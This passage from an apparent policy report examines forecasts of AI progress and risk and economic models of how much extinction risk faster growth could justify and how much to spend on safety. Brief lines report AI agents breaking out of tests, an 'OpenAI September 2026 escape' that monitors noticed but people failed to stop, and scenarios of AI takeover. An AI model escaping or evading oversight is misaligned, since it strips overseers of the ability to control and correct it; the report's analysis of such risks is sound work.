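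Questions about the economy are easier to check later. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The sample included 69 economists and 38 superforecasters (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The median member of each group expected the US economy to grow 2.5 percent a year, above the 2 percent typical of official and private medium-run forecasts.

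A median can hide an important minority view. Economists also gave a 14 percent chance to rapid AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. If growth were 10 percent a year in that case and 2.5 percent otherwise, the median outcome would still be 2.5 percent, but the average would be almost 3.6 percent. The 10 percent figure is invented, but any unlikely outcome with very large effects can shift the average without changing the median. A government that planned only for the median would be unprepared for such an outcome.

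Even specialists can misinterpret the questions they ask. *Introducing LEAP*, about the Institute's regular panel of AI experts, originally reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A critic pointed out that the experts had actually been asked to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events. If every expert were certain that progress would land between two scenarios, and that 23 percent of the panel would choose the faster one, the average answer would be 23 percent even though no one had given rapid progress that probability. The Institute corrected the wording.

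Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median short-range forecast was mostly accurate on tests of skills that matter for AI research. Three quarters of these forecasters also saw more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results. Their record is a much better reason to trust them about the speed of AI progress than about extinction, which also depends on how governments respond and whether people could recover.

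### Scenarios such as *AI 2027*

A scenario describes one possible future in detail. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research and has a superhuman programmer by March 2027 and vastly superhuman AI by the end of the year. In one ending, AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, developers slow down and keep control, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

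| *AI 2027* | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| In early 2026, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster | AI did a growing share of Anthropic's research, but the effect on overall speed was uncertain |
| From late 2025, the leading company trains models with 10²⁷ operations or more | Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ |
| In late 2026, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil | Evidence on starting pay in the most exposed occupations was mixed |
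| In January 2027, AI might be able to escape and survive on its own | Agents had broken out of tests, but people had regained control each time |

The scenario has predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than how companies would reach them, since Anthropic needed much less computing power than expected. Its most important predictions are about 2027, so it is too early to say whether it is right.

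Detail makes a scenario easier to believe but less likely to happen exactly as written. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11 percent chance. If one step fails, events could still reach the same outcome by another route. A scenario is therefore better for finding out what its writers assume than for estimating how likely the outcome is.

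Readers often take the date as a firm forecast anyway. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists 2027 in a table of experts' predictions for human-level AI. Kokotajlo was much less certain. In January 2026 he gave a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 90 percent chance that it would arrive by 2195.

### Failure-mode analysis

Engineers often start with an accident and ask which safeguards would have to fail for it to happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies this approach to three outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and permanent disempowerment. Each step towards any of these outcomes needs its own evidence. For example, evidence that an AI can hack a power station does not show that people would be unable to repair it.

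In simplified form, the calculation is

chance of permanent loss = (chance of catastrophe × chance that humanity does not recover) + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

People can agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe and still disagree about the risk of extinction or permanent collapse, because they differ on how likely humanity is to recover. Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, but one expects humanity to recover in 99 percent of cases and the other in 80 percent. Their estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent collapse are then 0.1 percent and 2 percent, a twentyfold difference. Disagreement about recovery may explain part of the gap between experts and superforecasters.

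The last term covers gradual disempowerment. If both people add 1 percent for it, their totals become 1.1 and 3 percent. Most of the more optimistic person's estimate then comes from a route that involves no disaster, so a question about catastrophe alone would leave it out.

The analysis does not assign a probability to any of the three outcomes. It recommends measuring narrower quantities, such as how often monitors notice dangerous behaviour in time and how often people then manage to stop it. These need separate measurements because people can fail to stop the behaviour even when monitors notice it in time, as in OpenAI's September 2026 escape.

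Such measurements would be much better evidence than another opinion survey. They still could not produce a reliable estimate of the probability of extinction, because a more capable AI might defeat safeguards that work today. Several safeguards can also fail for the same reason, so multiplying their separate failure rates could greatly understate the risk. The estimate would also leave out any failure modes that nobody has thought of.

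### Would anyone recognise a singularity?

Researchers can also test whether current events look like the start of a singularity or like an ordinary technological revolution. Nordhaus's tests do this with economic data. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five broader tests but does not score them, so the last column below contains this report's own assessment, based on the evidence of late 2026.

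| Test | Sign of a singularity | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple trends suddenly stop predicting what AI can do | Mixed |
| Self-improvement | AI substantially improves its own training, testing or use without human oversight | Not yet, but closer |
| Governance | Harm grows faster than oversight | Mixed |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data stop limiting AI | No |
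| Social adaptation | Events overwhelm jobs, schools and law within months | No |

Some kinds of AI progress have been easier to forecast than others. The length of tasks that AI can complete has followed a fairly steady trend since 2024, but progress in mathematics surprised AI researchers. People still supervised even the most automated research at Anthropic, and the feedback loop of AI improving AI was probably still too weak to sustain its own acceleration. Oversight worked well for the flaws in PHP but badly for the escaped agents. Computing power still matters, and in December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

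On this reading, late 2026 looks more like a very fast technological revolution than a singularity. However, the tests have no numerical thresholds, so another person could score them differently. Some also give little warning, because if events had overwhelmed schools and courts within months, the change would already be obvious. Poor government could cause the same failures of oversight without a singularity, so the self-improvement test is the most useful for early warning.

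Makrehchi also argues that history contains no true singularities. Printing, industrialisation and nuclear weapons all caused upheaval, but societies eventually developed rules and institutions to manage them. This history is only partly reassuring, because adapting could take decades, with avoidable deaths in the meantime, as in Ogburn's example of industrial accidents. People can also look back only on upheavals that humanity survived. Makrehchi accepts that AI could be manageable in most respects and still carry a small risk of something much worse.

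### The risks without numbers

Most published probabilities concern extinction, takeover or permanent disempowerment. These figures get so much attention partly because cost-benefit models of AI need them. Social fragmentation has no agreed threshold, so researchers describe it far more often than they estimate it. Saeri and colleagues come closest to estimating it. Their experts gave the concentration of power and resources an 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. If governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 11 percent, the same as for inequality and unemployment with those precautions. These estimates don't cover the loss of cooperation between groups.

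Grace and colleagues found that 71 percent of AI researchers thought worsening economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. This figure doesn't measure how likely they considered it, since people may worry about an outcome because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

Human hyperdevelopment gets even less attention. None of the 24 risks in the Delphi study is about enhanced humans. Forecasters could ask when embryo selection will raise average IQ by 15 points, or how many healthy people will have brain implants by 2040. These questions would have clear answers, but the answers wouldn't show whether an enhanced group still needed everyone else.

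Research on digital transformation uses numbers to measure things other than these risks. In *Digital Economy of Ukraine in the Era of Integrated Singularity*, Opanasyuk (2025) considers it inevitable that technological, financial, demographic and political singularities will coincide, and asks how Ukraine could benefit. He scores the country on five indicators and imagines three futures.

| Indicator | 2010 | 2025 | 2040, pessimistic | 2040, middle | 2040, optimistic |
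|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital economy, share of GDP | 1.5 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent | 18 percent | 25 percent |
| Research and development, share of GDP | 0.2 percent | 0.8 percent | 0.8 percent | 2 percent | 3 percent |
| IT specialists | 50,000 | 300,000 | 250,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| World-class data centres | 0–1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Exports of digital services | $0.5 billion | $8 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion | $55 billion |

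The indicators are easy to understand, and a government could check its progress against them. The forecasts are much weaker. Opanasyuk describes a simple exponential model with growth of up to 3 percent a year, and a multiplier of 1.5 to 2 in the optimistic case. Growth of 3 percent for 15 years would raise exports from $8 billion to about $12.5 billion, and applying the multiplier of 2 gives $25 billion, less than half the figure in the table. He also concludes that policy, not outside shocks, determines which of the three futures occurs, which is hard to believe for a country at war.

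All five indicators measure the size of the digital sector. They leave out who receives the income, whether displaced workers find other jobs, how well the country could cope with a cyberattack, and whether people could still correct or replace the AI systems they depended on. Ukraine could reach every optimistic target while a few foreign companies owned the data centres and most Ukrainians gained nothing. To assess fragmentation or loss of control, researchers would need to measure at least the share of digital income that goes to ordinary households and how long a ministry would take to switch to another AI supplier.

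## How much risk would faster growth be worth?

A government that reliably estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent would still have to decide whether AI's benefits were worth the risk. Economists often treat this as a gamble in which AI either makes people much richer or kills everyone. Under their usual assumptions, extra income justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain less and less from each increase. If AI also helped people live longer, that could justify a much larger risk. These models assume very fast growth, which may not be possible.

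### What a year of life is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts with the value people place on staying alive. Economists typically value the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that person might still live. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

The next step is a utility function, a formula for how good a year of life is at each level of consumption. Death counts as zero. With c for consumption and today's level set at 1, the function is

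u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), if γ > 1

The curvature γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, and to a quarter if γ is 2. Jones sets the constant ū so that a year of life today is worth six years' consumption. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, the utility of a year of life is then 6 + log c for a curvature of 1 and 7 − 1/c for a curvature of 2. Both equal 6 today, but 6 + log c rises without limit as people get richer, while 7 − 1/c never reaches 7.

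### The gamble

Suppose that AI brings 10 percent growth for 40 years, that the economy would not grow without it, and that all the growth arrives at once. Consumption rises by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With a curvature of 1, the utility of a year of life rises from 6 to 10. The gamble is worth taking if 10 times the chance of survival is more than 6, so people should accept a risk of extinction of up to 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent. With a curvature of 2, utility rises only to 6.98, and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/6.98, or about 14 percent.

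| Curvature | Utility of a year with AI | Highest acceptable risk | If income became infinite | If AI also doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 percent | Any risk short of certainty | 70 percent |
| 2 | 6.98 | 14 percent | 14 percent | 57 percent |
| 3 | 6.50 | 8 percent | 8 percent | 54 percent |

Curvature affects the acceptable risk far more than the amount of growth does. With a curvature of 2, even infinite income would hardly raise the acceptable risk, because a 55-fold rise already provides nearly all the benefit that money can bring. Jones finds it unappealing that a curvature of 1 would justify almost any risk for infinite income, and most estimates from people's choices are above 1. But those choices involve ordinary incomes and risks, so they are weak evidence about a 55-fold rise.

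Longer lives change the result because a second century of life adds about as much utility as the first. Doubling lifespans would therefore justify a risk of up to 50 percent, even if nobody became richer.

Jones's full model gives lower limits on acceptable risk, mainly because the economy in it also grows by 2 percent a year without AI. With a curvature of 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth and 7.1 percent for infinite income. If AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit for 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent. AI researchers' median estimate of 5 percent is therefore almost equal to the limit for 10 percent growth if AI only raises incomes, and well below the limit if AI also makes lives much longer. The case for taking the larger risk is weaker if safer AI could deliver the same medical advances a few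 decades later.

In another version, each year of 10 percent growth carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, and people can stop whenever they like. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss from a 1 percent risk then equals the gain from 10 percent growth. With a curvature of 1, this happens after 40 years and a total risk of 33 percent, and with a curvature of 2, after four and a half years and a total risk of 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year, they should never start, because the expected loss is already worth 12 percent of a year's consumption, more than the 10 percent gained from growth.

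### Why another model tolerates almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the danger into steps. "p(doom)" is a common shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. They calculate it from the chance that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over decisions from people (p₂), that its aims are wrong from the start (p₃), and that its aims are right at first but cannot be corrected later (p₄):

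p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each chance is 50 percent, the result is 12.5 + 6.25, or about 19 percent. The separate steps matter because the same total can come from AI that will probably never arrive or from AI that is certain to arrive and is probably safe, and only the second is likely to bring much growth.

The preferred case assumes a curvature of 1.5, growth of 30 percent a year with AI, and a discount rate of 3 percent, which gives the future less weight the further away it is. A planner acting for everyone would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If the danger kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never build the AI.

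The 0.28 percent depends heavily on a less visible assumption about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set that value at zero when consumption is at a bare minimum, and their results are consistent with people now consuming about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with Jones's figure of six. If it were worth six, the same equations would allow a risk of about 16 percent. Their model therefore supports tolerating almost no risk much less strongly than it appears to from the 0.28 percent figure alone.

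### How much to spend on safety

If AI is coming anyway, governments can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares such spending with the response to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of national output when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person.

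The best amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. Spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of this risk, and no amount could remove more than half. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This counts only people already alive. If Jones also gives weight to an equal number of future people, the best spending rises to 29.5 percent of output a year.

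Spending on safety is worthwhile, approximately, if the product of three numbers is above 1: the value of eliminating the removable risk, measured in years of output; the number of years available; and the share of that risk that spending a year's output would remove. In the main case, the product is 0.6 × 10 × 0.5 = 3. If safety work were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

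Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent of output and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the simulations, but it was zero in a third of them. Nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces the risk of extinction, so these results depend on the ranges he chose.

Growiec and Prettner instead calculate the most consumption that people would give up to remove the danger completely. With a curvature of 1, people would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption in the model grows by 30 percent a year and would return to today's level within about seven years. The result is also more robust than their 0.28 percent figure, since at this curvature a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption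 rather than 430.

Actual spending has been tiny by comparison. Estimates put spending on reducing catastrophic AI risks at about $50 million in 2020, and the number of people working on AI alignment at about 400 in 2022. Both figures are old, but a field of that size could not have made good use of even 1 percent of US output, or roughly $300 billion a year. The models give good reason to expand safety research quickly, but much less reason to choose any particular budget.

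### When slow adoption is best

Governments can also let AI spread gradually and watch for harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch to a new technology sector by sector. The new technology brings faster growth but may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely, so the best policy in the model is to start with the sectors where harm would be smallest and speed up adoption later.

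In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, the best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If it raises growth to 3.8 percent, the best path takes almost 60 years.

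In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and faster growth makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters relatively little. This result holds only where the damage would exceed the technology's output; where it would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The model also works only if growth stays below the discount rate of 4 percent, so its timetables do not apply to an economy growing by 10 or 30 percent a year.

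Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the idea that people learn about harm simply by waiting. In an invented example, AI brings benefits of 1 a year and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 a year. Committing to it for two years is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. But if the first year of use reveals any harm, and people can then stop, AI is worth trying when the chance of harm is as high as 40 percent. At that level, the expected loss of 0.6 in the first year is offset by a 60 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second.

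This is a strong argument for trying AI in offices and schools, where people can usually undo a mistake. It fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the trial. Caution should therefore depend on how reversible the harm is. A single speed limit for all AI would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it first in high-risk sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax equal to the expected harm to others would correct both problems if regulators could set it separately for each sector. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that such taxes are not enough when developers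 hold different beliefs about the risks and regulators cannot observe those beliefs. They propose that regulators first decide whether a system needs a limited trial, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

### Discounting and future generations

Even a discount rate that seems modest can give a distant catastrophe almost no weight. At 3 percent a year, well-being 196 years from now has about 0.28 percent of the weight of well-being today. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model is therefore as willing to accept certain extinction in 196 years as a 0.28 percent chance of extinction now.

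Giving the future more weight can make people either more or less cautious. When Jones uses a much lower discount rate with a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk for infinite income falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. Births continue at the same rate in the model, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the low discount rate gives the extra people great weight. Hardly anyone would accept a 91 percent chance of extinction for this, which is a good reason to distrust the formula at very low discount rates.

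Longtermists, who consider protecting the distant future a moral priority, argue that extinction would also prevent a vast number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's calculation supports their view, since it puts safety spending as high as 15.8 percent of output without counting people not yet born.

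His models also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people consider the risk of extinction much worse, because if only 10 percent died, the survivors could rebuild and have children. Jones accepts that this could justify more caution.

### Who takes the risk, and who decides?

Extinction would kill everyone, but people would not gain equally from growth. In the simple gamble with a curvature of 2, someone with half the average consumption should accept a risk of up to 28 percent for a 55-fold rise, while someone with twice the average should accept only 7 percent. Neither can opt out of the risk, and no single level of it suits both.

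The formula also fails for the very poor. It gives life a value of zero when consumption is a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less, and their lives are plainly worth living. A formula fitted to the average American is therefore a poor basis for a decision for the whole world.

Average consumption can also rise without most people benefiting. If 1 percent of people received all the growth, the average could still rise 55-fold, but the other 99 percent would be risking their lives without benefiting. The gamble is worth much more to most people if they have a secure claim on the gains beforehand, for example through publicly owned shares. Growiec raises a similar question about whether spending on safety is fair to today's poor, who have more urgent needs.

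In the models, a planner who weighs everyone's interests decides how much risk to take. Growiec and Prettner think a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the real decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take existential risks. Competition may also make them feel forced to take those risks. A risk that would be acceptable if the public had chosen it is harder to justify when a company imposes it.

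### Can people have the growth without the danger?

The gamble assumes that faster growth comes with danger. Growiec and Prettner defend this assumption by arguing that people decide too slowly for an economy growing by 30 percent a year, so explosive growth would require AI to take over the important decisions. In their alternative without a takeover, the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year.

This leaves out a middle course. In the earlier weak-link example, output rises tenfold even if people keep a tenth of all tasks, which could include the most important decisions. With a curvature of 2, a tenfold rise in consumption increases the utility of a year from 6 to 6.9, more than nine tenths of the gain from a 55-fold rise. The remaining gain would justify an extra extinction risk of only about 1.2 percent. If people could become ten times richer while keeping control, handing over the remaining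 decisions would bring too little benefit to justify the risk. The difficulty, again, is competition from companies and countries that did hand them over.

O'Neill and colleagues think the pursuit of growth is itself part of the danger. They favour limits on resource use and AI that works as a tool instead of acting on its own. Such limits would probably reduce the pressure to race, but if only one country adopted them, it would still face the same competition.

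Faster growth might also reduce danger. Jones reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest humanity may be advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety. If so, it could be best to grow faster and get through this period sooner. The argument is least convincing when the growth comes from the dangerous technology itself, because people would face the risk before they had the wealth to reduce it.

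### Losses that the models do not count

Most of these models include only income and survival. Ruan objects that this leaves out much of what makes a life good, including people's control over their own lives, the resilience of their institutions and a fair distribution of wealth. In the simple gamble, gradual disempowerment in a very rich country would count as a complete success, and social fragmentation would matter only if it reduced average consumption.

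Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment in their definition of doom, but treat it as no better than death in their calculations. Acemoglu and Lensman allow for damage to democracy but measure it in units of output, and nobody knows how much output that damage should equal.

Even a rough allowance for lost self-government can greatly lower the acceptable risk of extinction. In the simple gamble with a curvature of 2, if survivors have a 20 percent chance of living under a system they can never change, and value such a life half as much as they otherwise would, the highest acceptable risk falls from 14 percent to less than 5 percent. Ruan goes further and argues that beyond certain thresholds, no gain elsewhere can make up for a loss of self-government. A government that agreed would first rule out any path likely to end self-government, however rich it made people, and then compare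 the remaining paths.
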